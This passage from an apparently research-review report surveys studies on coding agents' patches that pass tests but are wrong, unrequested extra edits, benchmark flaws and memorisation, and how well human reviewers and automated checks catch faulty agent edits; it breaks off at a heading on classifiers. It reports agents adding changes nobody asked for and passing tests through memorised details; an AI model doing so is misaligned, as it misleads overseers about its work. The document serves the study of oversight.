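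Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks that developers use to train agents. They examined 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests. They counted a patch as wrong only if two stronger models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it changed behavior the original code and the developers' fix shared. By that standard, 26.1 percent were wrong. Another 37.3 percent were undetermined, and both models judged the remaining patches, about 37 percent, correct.

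The rule should undercount errors, because it misses incomplete fixes that break nothing. But it isn't fully reliable on the patches it does mark as wrong. When two of the researchers checked 15 of them, one agreed with the rule on 10 and the other on 12.

### After the patch is merged

Some accepted patches also need later repairs. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) follows 6,774 merged contributions from coding agents and compares them with human contributions to the same projects. The odds that a contribution later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans. If 10 percent of human contributions needed a fix, for example, about 15 percent of agent contributions would. Little about the contributions when they were merged showed which ones would need fixing.

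The tests that agents add to their own patches can also be poor evidence. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 merged agent patches meant to make programs faster. Eighteen did, while nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. In 17 of the 28 cases where the comparison was possible, the patch's tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them couldn't show that the patch had worked.

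### When tests reject correct patches

Correct patches also commonly fail the tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 59.4 percent of the tasks. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8 percent they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

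In one task, the issue was a request for a tool to read type information when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers wrote as part of their fix. That name isn't in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests start.

OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so 59.4 percent isn't the rate for the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks make up at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. A model that has memorized the expected function name can pass a test that a better programmer who hasn't seen the name would fail.

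OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Human reviewers judged 249 of the 731 tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents with a final human check counted 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent are broken. Some tests were again too strict, but human reviewers most often pointed to tests that checked too little in 9.4 percent of the tasks. The same benchmark can therefore reject good patches on some tasks and accept bad ones on others.

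Zhang and colleagues judged 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks and found that 55 percent had tests that could reject a correct fix. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed SWE-bench's tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. These results are compatible because a test that requires an arbitrary function name causes a wrong rejection only when someone writes a correct patch that uses another name, and many failing patches are wrong.

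Both errors matter for an agent that corrects itself. A strict test that checks an irrelevant detail would make the system throw away a good correction, and perhaps keep trying until it found one that matched the detail. Adding more such tests would make this worse.

Some newer benchmarks combine tests with human standards. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the FrontierCode benchmark from the AI company Cognition uses held-out tests and criteria written by project maintainers, including whether a patch stays within the scope of the task. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition reports a false positive rate 81 percent lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, though this is the company's assessment of its own benchmark.

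### How much do agents change unnecessarily?

A patch can be correct and still contain changes that nobody asked for. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) measured such changes in November 2026 for 18 models, including recent ones like Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Its main analysis covers 6,728 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified.

They split each patch into blocks of changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the benchmark's tests. If the tests still passed, they called the block unneeded. By this measure, an average of 11 percent of the code blocks in each agent's patch were unneeded. That average is low partly because many patches have only one code block, which is needed by definition. Across a pool of 14,591 code blocks, about 26 percent were unneeded.

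For the median model, agents' patches change 2.33 times as many lines as developers' patches do. But most of the extra edits add tests or documentation, which a reviewer may welcome. The same procedure also marks 33 percent of developers' code blocks as not needed by the tests.

A block that the tests don't need may still do something useful. Goel and colleagues had a model write scripts that called the changed code, and ran them on the full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developers' fix. The results for 3,559 unneeded blocks were:

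| Effect of the block | Blocks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the developers' fix in cases the tests don't cover | 1,263 | 35.5% |
| Adds behavior that the developers' fix doesn't have | 1,586 | 44.6% |
| Mixed results, or unlike either version | 302 | 8.5% |
| No difference found | 408 | 11.5% |

Nearly nine in ten of these blocks change what the program does, so a reviewer can't skip them as harmless. The second row also comes closest to measuring unwanted behavior in the newest models, although it counts blocks, and some of the added behavior may be acceptable.

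Whether agents over-edit more than developers depends on which code counts as needed. If only the benchmark's tests determine this, the average share of needed code is 2.3 percentage points higher for agents than for developers. If blocks that match the developers' fix also count, the agents' share is 4.5 points lower. This second standard favors developers because any block of theirs that changes behavior automatically matches their own fix.

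The amount of unneeded code also varies between models with the same freedom to edit. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81 percent of the tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task, while Gemini left 1.23.

### What happens when agents trim their patches

Goel and colleagues tried two ways of removing unneeded changes from patches. A block of changes counts as needed if the benchmark's tests require it or if it matches the developers' fix. In the first method, a model, usually the one that had written the patch, looked at the issue and the finished patch, tried to justify each change, and dropped those it couldn't. In the second, a program removed each block if the project's existing tests and the agent's own tests still passed without it. This worked only for patches with suitable tests.

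| | Model justifies each change | Program trims to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Code blocks removed | 1,238 | 863 |
| Share of removed blocks that were unneeded | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Share of all unneeded blocks removed | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Patches still passing when retested | 98.2% | 89.1% |

The models were fairly careful but missed almost two thirds of the unneeded code. Trimming the patches to what the tests required removed more of it, but over half of the blocks it removed were needed, and about one patch in nine stopped solving its task. Most of the needed code it removed was for cases that neither the project's tests nor the agent's tests covered.

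Keeping only the edits needed to pass the tests can turn a correct patch into an overfitting one. Suppose an agent learns that a company card is barred on certain dates and adds a check to both its hotel and its flight bookings. If the tests cover only hotels, a program that trims the patch this way removes the flight check. The smaller patch still passes, but the agent will keep trying to buy flights with the card on barred dates.

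### Would typed edits have stopped the wrong patches?

Limiting the agent to typed edits would not have stopped the faulty sympy patch, which adds one condition to one check, because ANNEAL's short list of operations includes exactly that kind of change. In another equally small error from *SWE-ABS*, 25 patches passed a database password to another program without first converting it to text. The original tests missed this because they used only passwords that were already text. Both faults lie in the content of a small edit, and weak tests let such patches pass whether or not the agent can edit freely.

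The restriction should help more with unrequested changes. Of the 77 patches that Wang and colleagues examined, 21 differed from the developers' fix because the agent had changed something extra, and 4 because it had left something out. If every change had to be a separate typed edit tied to a failure, these additions would be easier to see, and the system could refuse those with no evidence to support them. But a system that required a failing test for every edit would also refuse many of the 1,263 blocks that match the developers' fix in untested cases.

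None of these studies varies only the edit restriction. The early tools and today's agents also differ in almost every other way, and the Synapse comparison changed both the tests and the edit types. Long and Rinard came closest by giving the same search tools a wider choice of edits, but those tools didn't use a language model. Goel and colleagues planned to test instructions to leave unrelated code alone, but didn't run the experiment. A direct test would give one model the same tasks and budget twice, once with free editing and once with a fixed list of operations, and judge both sets of patches with the same held-out tests. It would also have to count the correct repairs that the list made impossible.

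## Do reviewers notice when a plausible patch is wrong?

Reviewers often miss wrong patches that look plausible. In the clearest experiment, student developers who were given an overfitting fix (one that passes every test but is wrong) submitted an overfitting patch 67.5 percent of the time. Professional engineers generally do better, but poor patches seem to mislead them too. Most of the patches in these experiments were small edits in a single place, so the results are directly relevant to the claim that a reviewer can understand a typed edit.

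### Fixing a bug with a right or a wrong suggestion

Eladawy and colleagues recruited 40 students from two university software engineering courses. The students had a median of six years' programming experience. Each tried to fix four real bugs from open-source Java projects, with about 30 minutes for each bug. For one bug, the student had only the project's code and tests. The other three bugs each came with a suggested fix: one from the project's own developers, a correct one from a repair tool, and a wrong one from a repair tool.

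Every suggestion passed all the tests. The students didn't know where a suggestion came from or whether it was right, and the instructions warned them that a patch can pass the tests without fixing the bug. The researchers then judged the submitted patches by hand and with held-out tests.

| Suggestion | Correct patch | Overfitting patch | Patch that fails a test | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
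| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong, from a tool | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, from the developers | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The counts add up to 169, although there were only 160 sessions. For one bug, the tool's correct fix was identical to the developers' fix, so nine sessions appear in both of the last two rows.

Students given a correct suggestion submitted a correct patch 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for students given no suggestion and 20 percent for those given a wrong one. The drop from 37.5 to 20 percent might be due to chance, which would produce a drop that large about 6 to 8 percent of the time. The rise in overfitting patches, from 6 to 27, is much too large to be due to chance.

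The paper's headline figures are a 14,000 percent increase in success with a correct suggestion and a 65 percent decrease with a wrong one. They look much more dramatic than the percentages above because they are changes in odds (successes divided by failures).

Many students had doubts about the wrong suggestions. They rated these suggestions 6.05 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.75 for the tools' correct ones. One student described a wrong suggestion as "treating symptoms rather than disease". But most of them still submitted an overfitting patch.

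The students also had to explain what had caused each bug. They didn't show that they understood it in 30 percent of the sessions with a correct suggestion and 75 percent of those with a wrong one. When they didn't understand the bug, they submitted the suggestion about three quarters of the time, whether it was right or wrong. Students with a wrong suggestion spent an average of 23.5 minutes on a bug, only slightly less than the 24.9 minutes they spent with no suggestion.

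Eight of the nine wrong suggestions came from TBar, a tool that fills in fixed repair templates and is therefore close to a typed-edit system. The experiment shows that people can miss the error in a small, patterned edit even when they have the code, the tests and half an hour to look. It doesn't show that template edits mislead people more than other edits do, because the researchers chose bugs for which the tools had produced both a right and a wrong suggestion, and didn't try to balance the tools. They also left out bugs that needed changes in several places.

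### How accurate do suggestions need to be?

The counts in the table allow a rough estimate of when suggestions do more good than harm. If a share *p* of a tool's suggestions is correct, then out of 100 bugs

```
correct patches     = 97.8 × p + 20 × (1 - p)
overfitting patches = 67.5 × (1 - p)
```

| Share of suggestions that are correct | Correct patches | Overfitting patches |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 38 | 15 |
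| 10% | 28 | 61 |
| 25% | 39 | 51 |
| 50% | 59 | 34 |
| 80% | 82 | 14 |
| 90% | 90 | 7 |

Suggestions increase the number of correct patches once about 22 percent of the suggestions are right, but they also increase the number of overfitting patches until about 78 percent are right. Between those two rates, developers fix more bugs but also let more hidden faults into the program.

The early repair tools fall below both thresholds, since only 5 to 11 percent of their plausible patches were correct. Today's coding agents are near or above the second threshold, since roughly 75 to 90 percent of their patches that pass a benchmark's tests are correct. The estimate assumes that people check suggestions equally carefully however reliable the tool is. If they check less carefully when most suggestions are right, the second threshold will be higher.

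### Do experienced developers do better?

Eladawy and colleagues found no sign that more experienced participants were better at spotting wrong suggestions, or at fixing bugs in general. But all the participants were students, with a median of less than two years of Java experience.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), Tao, Kim and colleagues recruited a wider range of people: 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers from 11 companies, and 23 people from Amazon's crowdsourcing site, most of whom were developers. They asked each person to fix up to five real Java bugs. For each bug, participants saw either the name of the faulty method, a low-quality patch or a high-quality patch. The patches came from GenProg and PAR, and all passed the tests.

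| What the participant saw | Patches submitted | Correct | Share correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the faulty method | 109 | 52 | 48% | 17.3 min |
| Low-quality patch | 112 | 37 | 33% | 16.3 min |
| High-quality patch | 116 | 82 | 71% | 14.7 min |

Tao and colleagues called a patch "high-quality" if it was the more acceptable of the two for its bug, as ranked by 85 developers and students in an earlier survey. The label doesn't mean the patch was correct, and *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (Cambronero, Shen and colleagues, 2019) reports that only three of the five high-quality patches fully fixed the bug. After adjusting for the bug, the type of participant and their experience, Tao and colleagues found a clear benefit from the better patches, but the harm from the poorer ones could have been chance (p = 0.09).

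The engineers, students and crowdsourced workers all did best with a high-quality patch and worst with a low-quality one. In this experiment, each additional year of Java experience raised the odds of a correct patch by about 13 percent, with other factors held equal. But participants with above-average experience were still correct only 45 percent of the time with a low-quality patch, compared with 60 percent when given only the method's name. Experience helped whatever people were shown, with no sign that it reduced the effect of a low-quality patch in particular.

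The results for individual bugs depended heavily on the patch. The hardest bug needed a missing condition, several lines above the statement that crashed. Nobody fixed it with only the method's name or with the low-quality patch, while 70 percent of the patches from people who saw the high-quality one were correct. For another bug, the low-quality patch deleted the code inside a loop, and people who saw it did no worse than people who saw only the method's name. The researchers suspect that such a crude change made participants wary. A wrong edit that looked more sensible might have done more damage.

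### Judging patches instead of writing them

In both experiments, people had to produce a fix themselves. Someone overseeing an agent more often has to accept or reject a finished edit. An experiment at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam comes closer to that situation.

In this experiment, 72 master's students in computer science reviewed patches for seven security holes in real Java projects. They had about an hour and a half of training in recognizing such holes, plus an introduction to repair tools. For each hole, they saw up to five patches from different tools in an editor that highlighted the faulty line. The students knew that all the patches had passed the tests, and had to label each one as correct, partially correct or wrong. A partially correct patch closed the security hole but might break something else. Three experts had already classified the patches by hand.

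| What the students did | Share |
|---|---|
| Recognized a wrong patch as wrong | 43.33% |
| Called a wrong patch correct | 10.89% |
| Recognized a correct patch as correct | 24.32% |
| Called a partially correct patch correct | about 7% |

The students recognized wrong patches more often than correct ones, which the researchers find encouraging. But this could partly reflect a general reluctance to call any patch correct, since someone who labelled every patch "wrong" would recognize all the wrong ones without looking at them.

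The students were a little over twice as likely to label a patch "correct" when it was correct as when it was wrong. At these rates, if half of the patches a reviewer sees are correct, about 69 percent of those the reviewer calls correct really are. If only one patch in ten is correct, the figure falls to about 20 percent. A verdict of "correct" from these students was therefore some evidence, but not enough to make up for a tool that was usually wrong. They also failed to recognize about three quarters of the correct patches, so relying on their verdicts would mean losing most of the good repairs.

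Students also had to adopt one patch for each hole, even when they liked none of them. One wrote "I don't want to choose either of them" about a set that contained three correct patches. The number of students who adopted a patch therefore doesn't measure how many approved of it. A review screen for an agent's edits would have the same defect if it didn't let reviewers reject all the options.

### What a label does to the verdict

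After the students had made their choices, they were told that one tool specialized in security and could change their minds. One group was told the truth, while the other was told that a general-purpose tool was the specialist. The real security tool produced a correct patch for only one of the seven holes.

In both groups, more students adopted the patches from the tool with the security label. Many of these switches left patch quality the same or made it worse. In the group given the true label, students switched from one wrong patch to another 36 times and from a correct patch to a wrong one 17 times. The false label seemed to influence students at least as much as the true one, although the researchers couldn't establish statistically whether the two had the same effect.

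They suggest that the students deferred to a supposed authority. The study had no control group that reconsidered its choices without hearing about a security tool, so some of the changes may have been ordinary second thoughts. But second thoughts alone wouldn't explain why adoption shifted towards whichever tool had the label.

This matters for audit records because they contain many labels, such as "security fix" or "14 of 14 tests passed". These may make a reviewer more willing to accept an edit without helping them judge whether it is right. The agent's stated reason could have a similar effect. None of the patches in these experiments came with an explanation from the tool, so the experiments don't show how much a persuasive one would matter.

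### Choosing between edits of the same type

Cambronero and colleagues tested something very close to typed edits, though with only 12 participants, all computer science doctoral students at MIT with at least four years of programming experience. Each tried to fix two bugs, one in the libtiff image library and one in PHP. Six participants saw the exact line at fault. The other six saw five patches for each bug, all of which changed that line and passed the tests. The participants didn't know that one of the five was correct.

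All ten patches did the same kind of thing: they added a condition to an existing check. In PHP, the faulty code shortened a length that it should have left alone, and the right repair was to stop it from doing so. Here are the original check, the correct patch and one of the wrong ones:

```c
// Original
if (len > s1_len - offset)

// Correct patch: the check is now never true
if ((len > s1_len - offset) && !(1))

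// Wrong patch: the check now also depends on ht
if ((len > s1_len - offset) && !(ht == 4))
```

A record of typed edits would list the same operation and target for both patches. Only the content would differ, and to judge that, a reviewer has to know how PHP is supposed to compare strings.

The people who saw the patches produced no more correct fixes than those who saw only the line, and they weren't faster. Seven of their 12 submissions were supplied patches, unchanged, and few of those were correct. In five cases, the participant chose a patch that passed the tests and never tried another. The group spent only about a fifth of its time reading the patches. It spent the rest on the surrounding code, the tests and the background information, mostly to find out what the program was meant to do.

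The participants in this experiment had a precise location and a narrow edit type and still mostly chose badly, which illustrates the limits of both. But the experiment involved only six people and two bugs, so it can't show that supplied patches never help.

### Are smaller changes easier to review?

None of the experiments in this section compared small and large patches for the same bug. People may well review a one-line edit better than a long one, but these experiments didn't test that.

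The closest evidence comes from Cambronero and colleagues, who report that participants spent little time on patches that made larger changes, such as removing an entire branch of the program. One such patch for each bug took up an average of 3.1 percent of the available time. For PHP, it was the correct patch, so their reluctance to consider it put them at a disadvantage.

However, the difference in attention is fairly small. If participants spent 21 percent of their time on five patches, the other four took up about 4.5 percent each. The "larger" patches also weren't longer. In the PHP example, the correct patch removed a branch by adding a few characters. At most, the result suggests that people avoid edits with a drastic effect, not that they avoid long ones.

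Small edits could also have a drawback that these experiments don't measure. A short change is quick to approve, and a reviewer who sees only the changed line may not read the code or instructions around it, where the participants at MIT spent most of their time. It would take another experiment to find out whether reviewers use the time they save on reading the edit to check its consequences.

### When wrong patches do no harm

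Liang, Ji and colleagues argue in *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (2021) that even wrong patches can help people understand a bug if they have the right tool to review them. Their tool, InPaFer, compares what the program does under each candidate patch and turns the differences into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the fault is in a particular method or whether line 321 should run during the failing test. Each answer removes the patches that contradict it.

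In a simulation on 88 bugs in which every question was answered correctly, the questions removed all the wrong patches for 42 bugs and none for 21. Wrong patches seem to remain mainly because they make the program behave the same way as the other patches during the failing test.

The researchers then divided 30 students into three groups of ten and gave them four bugs to fix, with 30 minutes for each. For two of the bugs, all the patches were wrong. The table shows how many of the ten students in each group fixed the bug, with the group in brackets.

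| Bug | Patches supplied | Correct ones | Without patches | With patches alone | With patches and InPaFer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 4 | 1 (A) | 9 (C) | 10 (B) |
| 2 | 48 | 1 | 8 (B) | 6 (A) | 10 (C) |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 5 (A) | 8 (C) | 10 (B) |
| 4 | 24 | 0 | 10 (B) | 5 (A) | 9 (C) |

For the two bugs with only wrong patches, students fixed the bug in 15 of 20 sessions without patches, 13 with patches alone and 19 with InPaFer. The wrong patches for bug 3 contained part of the right code, which some students said gave them the idea for a fix. The patches for bug 4 contained nothing useful, and only half of the students who were given those patches alone fixed the bug.

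The way the students were grouped makes the size of these effects uncertain. Group A had the lowest score on all four bugs, with or without patches, and was the only group that never used InPaFer. Its members may have been weaker or less well prepared. If so, wrong patches hurt less on bug 4 than they appear to in the table, and InPaFer helped less on bug 3. Outside group A, students with InPaFer did about as well on bug 4 as students without patches, at 9 and 10 out of 10.

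A second study supports the more modest conclusion that wrong patches needn't do harm. It had 20 new participants, including eight company developers, and compared InPaFer with a ranked list of suspicious lines. On the two bugs with only wrong patches, participants succeeded in 19 of 20 sessions with InPaFer and in 17 with the list.

InPaFer makes reviewers decide what the program should do before they settle on a patch. The students who worked with Eladawy and colleagues could skip that step because they already had a patch that passed. Reviewers of typed edits could answer a similar question before seeing the edit. In the hotel example from earlier, the review screen might display "Should the agent still check with the traveller before booking a non-refundable room?" and then show whether the edit matches the answer. Nobody in these studies tried this with an agent's instructions, and a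 question helps only if it covers something the edit changes.

### What developers accept at work

Companies that use repair tools have published how often their developers accept the suggested fixes. *Getafix* (Scott, Bader and Chandra, 2019) describes Facebook's pattern-learning tool, which proposes a fix when another program warns of a likely bug, such as the use of a value that may be missing. The tool shows developers only its highest-ranked fix, and only if that fix removes the warning. In the first three months, developers dealt with about 250 missing-value warnings that came with a suggested fix.

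| What the developer did | Share |
|---|---|
| Accepted the suggestion | 42% |
| Wrote a different fix of their own | 19% |
| Used a fix that Getafix knew but had ranked lower | 10% |
| Added an assertion that silenced the warning | 10% |
| Removed the code | 10% |
| Wrote a fix with the same effect as the suggestion | 9% |

For two other kinds of warning, developers accepted about 60 percent of the suggestions. Scott and colleagues had left out patterns that only delete code or add an assertion, because these produced too many candidates to rank well. They also didn't want to encourage developers to suppress warnings.

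SapFix, another tool at Facebook, proposes fixes for crashes that automatic testing finds. According to Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz*, an engineer always confirms a fix before the company deploys it. Eladawy and colleagues report that developers judged 48 percent of SapFix's patches correct but modified half of those anyway, so they used only about a quarter of the patches unchanged.

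The figures for a recent AI agent are similar. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila and Tait, 2025) describes an agent at Meta that fixes code after a test fails. Over three months, engineers reviewed 80 percent of its fixes and merged 31.5 percent of those, or about a quarter of all its fixes. Some engineers said that a partly correct fix had been a good starting point for their own.

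These figures show that developers don't accept every patch, but not how often they notice a wrong one. Suppose a tool proposes 100 patches, half of them correct. A careful team might accept 42 correct patches and no wrong ones, while a careless team might accept 21 of each. Both would have a 42 percent acceptance rate. To tell the teams apart, somebody would have to check which of the accepted patches were wrong. Developers also reject correct patches because of their style, as METR's maintainers did with some of the agents' patches.

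Reviewers' patience is limited too. Noller and Gao (2021), in *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair*, surveyed 103 software practitioners, and 72 percent were willing to review patches from repair tools. Asked how many they would review before losing trust or interest, 72 percent said five or fewer. If one in ten of a tool's patches is correct, there is a 59 percent chance that the first five are all wrong, compared with about 1 in 3,000 if four in five are correct. The survey answers are stated preferences, so people might behave differently at work.

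### How far do these results apply to agents?

The experiments may understate how often reviewers who know a system well would notice a wrong patch. They mostly involved students working on code they had never seen, often with a time limit, who had to rely on tests and short descriptions to learn what the program should do. An engineer who has looked after a booking agent for a year knows that it must ask before it books a non-refundable room, and would probably notice an edit that removed the question.

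There are also reasons to expect worse results at work. Participants knew they were in a study, and in most of the experiments the instructions warned them that a suggestion might be wrong. They had only a few bugs to deal with and at least 20 minutes for most of them. Someone supervising an agent may see dozens of edits a week, most of them correct, and be under pressure to approve them quickly.

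The wrong patches in the experiments came from older repair tools, and some were crude enough to arouse suspicion. A language model writes more natural code and can give a reason for every edit, which might help a reviewer find a mistake or make it harder to find. Meta's acceptance figures are for a modern agent, but they don't show which merged fixes were wrong.

The gap is even wider for edits to a skill. A skill's instructions are in plain language, so a reviewer can read them without being a programmer, but may understand every word and still not foresee how the model will apply an instruction, as with the earlier line about goodwill payments.

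Until someone tests reviewers on agents' edits, a team could test its own reviewers by adding a few edits known to be wrong to the review queue, keeping them out of the live system, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Adding some edits known to be correct would show how many good corrections they reject. The planted edits should pass the same form checks and tests as the real ones, because only reviewers can catch the mistakes that get past those checks.

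## Which further checks catch the wrong patches that remain?

Several kinds of check can catch wrong patches that have passed their tests, but all of them miss some, and most reject some correct patches. A system can generate more tests, compare how a program runs before and after a patch, or use a trained classifier. It can also stop the agent from weakening the checks and run them automatically at every edit. Typed edits make some of these checks easier to run, but they don't specify what the program or skill is supposed to do.

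### What a check leaves behind

Suppose 100 patches pass their tests and 30 of them are correct. A further check catches 70 percent of the wrong patches and rejects 10 percent of the correct ones. It removes 49 wrong patches and 3 correct ones, which leaves 27 correct and 21 wrong. The share of correct patches rises from 30 to 56 percent, but almost half of the remaining patches are still wrong.

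In general, if a check catches a share *d* of the wrong patches and rejects a share *f* of the correct ones, then

```
correct per wrong patch, after  =  correct per wrong patch, before × (1 - f) / (1 - d)
```

In the example, the multiplier is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. It stays the same whatever the starting mix, but its practical value doesn't:

| Correct patches, of 100 | Correct kept | Wrong kept | Share correct afterwards | Correct rejected | Wrong rejected |
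|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 27 | 25% | 1 | 63 |
| 30 | 27 | 21 | 56% | 3 | 49 |
| 90 | 81 | 3 | 96% | 9 | 7 |

The top row resembles early repair tools, and the bottom row resembles the better results for recent coding agents. In the bottom row, the check rejects more correct patches than wrong ones, so a team might see it as a nuisance and switch it off, even though it still removes 7 of the 10 wrong patches.

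A check should therefore be judged on more than its detection rate. Wu and colleagues recommend recording the wrong patches caught together with the correct patches kept, the cases left unresolved and the cost. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) uses 82,579 candidate patches to evaluate the tests that coding agents write on the first two measures, and finds that tests can reject wrong patches and still be unreliable. For instance, a test that fails every patch rejects all the wrong ones, but also all the correct ones.

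### Tests generated from the faulty program

Test generators can try far more inputs than a person would, but they don't supply the correct outputs. A common solution is to run the current program and record its output as the expected result. If the program is faulty, some of those expected results will be wrong.

For a stay from day 8 to day 20, for example, the blackout function from the first section returns "no" when the right answer is "yes". A test generated from that function would expect "no", so it would pass Patch A, which is wrong and also returns "no", and reject Patch B, which is correct and returns "yes".

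Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2017), in *Test Case Generation for Program Repair*, tried two ways around this on 224 bugs from Defects4J. For tools that can list many plausible patches, they chose the patch that failed the fewest generated tests, since even a correct patch may fail a few. For Nopol, which builds a condition to satisfy the tests, they added generated tests one at a time and dropped any that left Nopol unable to find a patch. The added tests often changed the patch but weren't effective at turning wrong patches into correct ones.

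A revised study, *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018), explains why. It covers the same number of bugs but tests only one repair tool, Nopol. Nopol found patches for 42 of the bugs, and two of those patches were correct.

| Problem with Nopol's original patch | Patches | Improved with generated tests | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke something that had worked | 19 | 16 | 2 |
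| Fixed only part of the bug | 13 | 2 | 2 |

Six patches had both problems, and one of the patches made worse in the top row had no detected regression to begin with. The rows differ because the tests record the unpatched program's output as the right answer, so they can detect regressions where the program already works but can't guide the repair where it is faulty.

Both correct patches stayed correct, and one of the 40 wrong patches became correct. Fourteen of the wrong patches passed every generated test, even after Yu and colleagues used the developers' fixes to correct the expected answers. Nopol alone took at most 17 minutes per bug. With generated tests, it usually took under two hours, but it averaged about 24 hours for one bug.

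The same approach could work for an agent's skill. A team could record how a booking agent handled ordinary requests before an edit, then check that it handles them the same way afterwards. This could reveal that the agent has stopped asking about non-refundable rooms, but not whether its new way of handling blackout dates is right.

### Tests written by a language model

A language model can avoid part of this problem by reading a bug report and working out what the answer should be. Researchers often look for a test that fails on the faulty code and passes on the developers' fix. According to *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026), filtering agents' patches with such tests makes the remaining patches substantially more likely to be correct. But even a valid test may cover only one form of the bug and lead the agent towards a partial repair.

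Agents often write tests too late to show that the bug was there. Goel and colleagues traced the order of edits in 5,439 patches that included tests. In 52 percent of them, the agent wrote all the surviving tests after its last needed change to the code. Only 8.7 percent came with a recorded run in which a test failed before the fix and passed after it. A test written after the fix may simply record what the patched program does. A system can check for this by undoing the patch and confirming that the new test fails.

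Adding tests from several sources also seems to help. Extra tests from *Probe to Generate* (2026) lowered the scores of ten leading agents on SWE-bench Verified by 4.2 to 9.0 percent. They mostly caught different wrong patches than the *UTBoost* tests did, so neither set could have replaced the other.

### Comparing runs before and after a patch

A check can look at how much a patch changes the program's behavior, which doesn't require knowing the correct outputs. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a correct patch should change the program's behavior on the failing tests and mostly preserve it on the passing ones.

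Their tool runs each test before and after the patch and records which statements the program executes. It then finds the longest sequence of statements that appears in the same order in both runs, and calculates

```
distance = 1 - (length of the shared sequence / length of the longer run)
```

A distance of 0 means the runs are identical. The tool rejects a patch if any passing test has a distance of 0.25 or more. It also rejects a patch if the largest distance on a passing test is at least as large as the average distance on the failing tests.

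One wrong patch in the study was for a method that crashed when drawing a chart with no data. The patch made the method stop immediately, so it never drew anything. The patch passed the tests because they checked only that nothing crashed. But in a test that had passed before the patch, the program originally drew a chart, and with the patch it skipped the drawing. If this shortened the run from 50 statements to 5, the distance between the two runs would be 0.9.

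The tool also generates random inputs. The correct outputs for these are also unknown, so the tool treats each input as a passing or failing test based on whether the existing test with the most similar run passes or fails.

Xiong and colleagues tried the method on 139 patches from repair tools. It caught 62 of the 110 wrong patches and rejected none of the 29 correct ones. Without the generated inputs, it would have caught 54. It also rejected 16 of 194 correct fixes written by developers. In ten of those 16, the program behaved almost the same as before but used different statements, such as a call to another method that does the same job.

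Most of the misses came from weak tests. In 27 cases, the generator failed to produce tests that reached the patched method or exposed the wrong behavior. In 21, only one failing test covered the patched method, so the tool had little or no normal behavior to compare. The method did worse on a later collection of patches, where it caught only 38.9 percent of the wrong ones, according to Zhang and colleagues, who built the ComPass classifier discussed below. Their other figures imply that the method rejected about a fifth of the correct patches.

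The study also found that the size of an edit could not separate correct patches from wrong ones. A size limit strict enough to exclude 56 percent of the wrong patches would also have excluded at least two thirds of the correct ones. This is direct evidence against treating small edits as safe, at least among patches that already pass their tests.

Checking patches against a list of suspicious kinds of change, the anti-patterns of Tan and colleagues, was more useful. It caught 27 wrong patches and rejected one correct one. The comparison of runs had missed 14 of those 27, so the two checks together would have caught 76 of the 110 wrong patches. Looking for new crashes caught no wrong patches at first, and three when the researchers used more tests.

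For an agent that follows a skill, the sequence of tool calls is the closest equivalent to a list of executed statements. A team could check whether an edit about blackout dates changes the calls the agent makes for ordinary bookings. A language model's output varies from run to run, so the team would first have to run the unedited skill several times to measure how much the calls differ without the edit.

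### Comparing a patch with a known correct fix

If a correct fix already exists, a test generator can record its outputs and check other patches against them. Ye and colleagues did this with about 4.5 million generated tests, which caught 274 of the 381 patches (72 percent) that earlier researchers had labeled as overfitting. The tests also flagged 16 of the 257 patches labeled correct. Ten of these were the mislabeled patches mentioned earlier, and six were false alarms.

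Three of the false alarms arose because the developers' fix was imperfect or had been optimized. Others came from inputs the program was never meant to handle. A person therefore still needs to judge any difference from the reference fix.

This method is for researchers evaluating repair tools. An agent in use has no reference fix, since anyone who had one could install it instead of the agent's patch. But after an engineer has corrected a bad edit by hand, a team can still use tests generated from the corrected version to find other proposals that would have been wrong. Reusing tests also saves time. Test generation took over 87 percent of the time in the study by Ye and colleagues, and tests from an earlier project caught 219 of the 381 patches without the need to generate new ones.

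### Classifiers that read the patch

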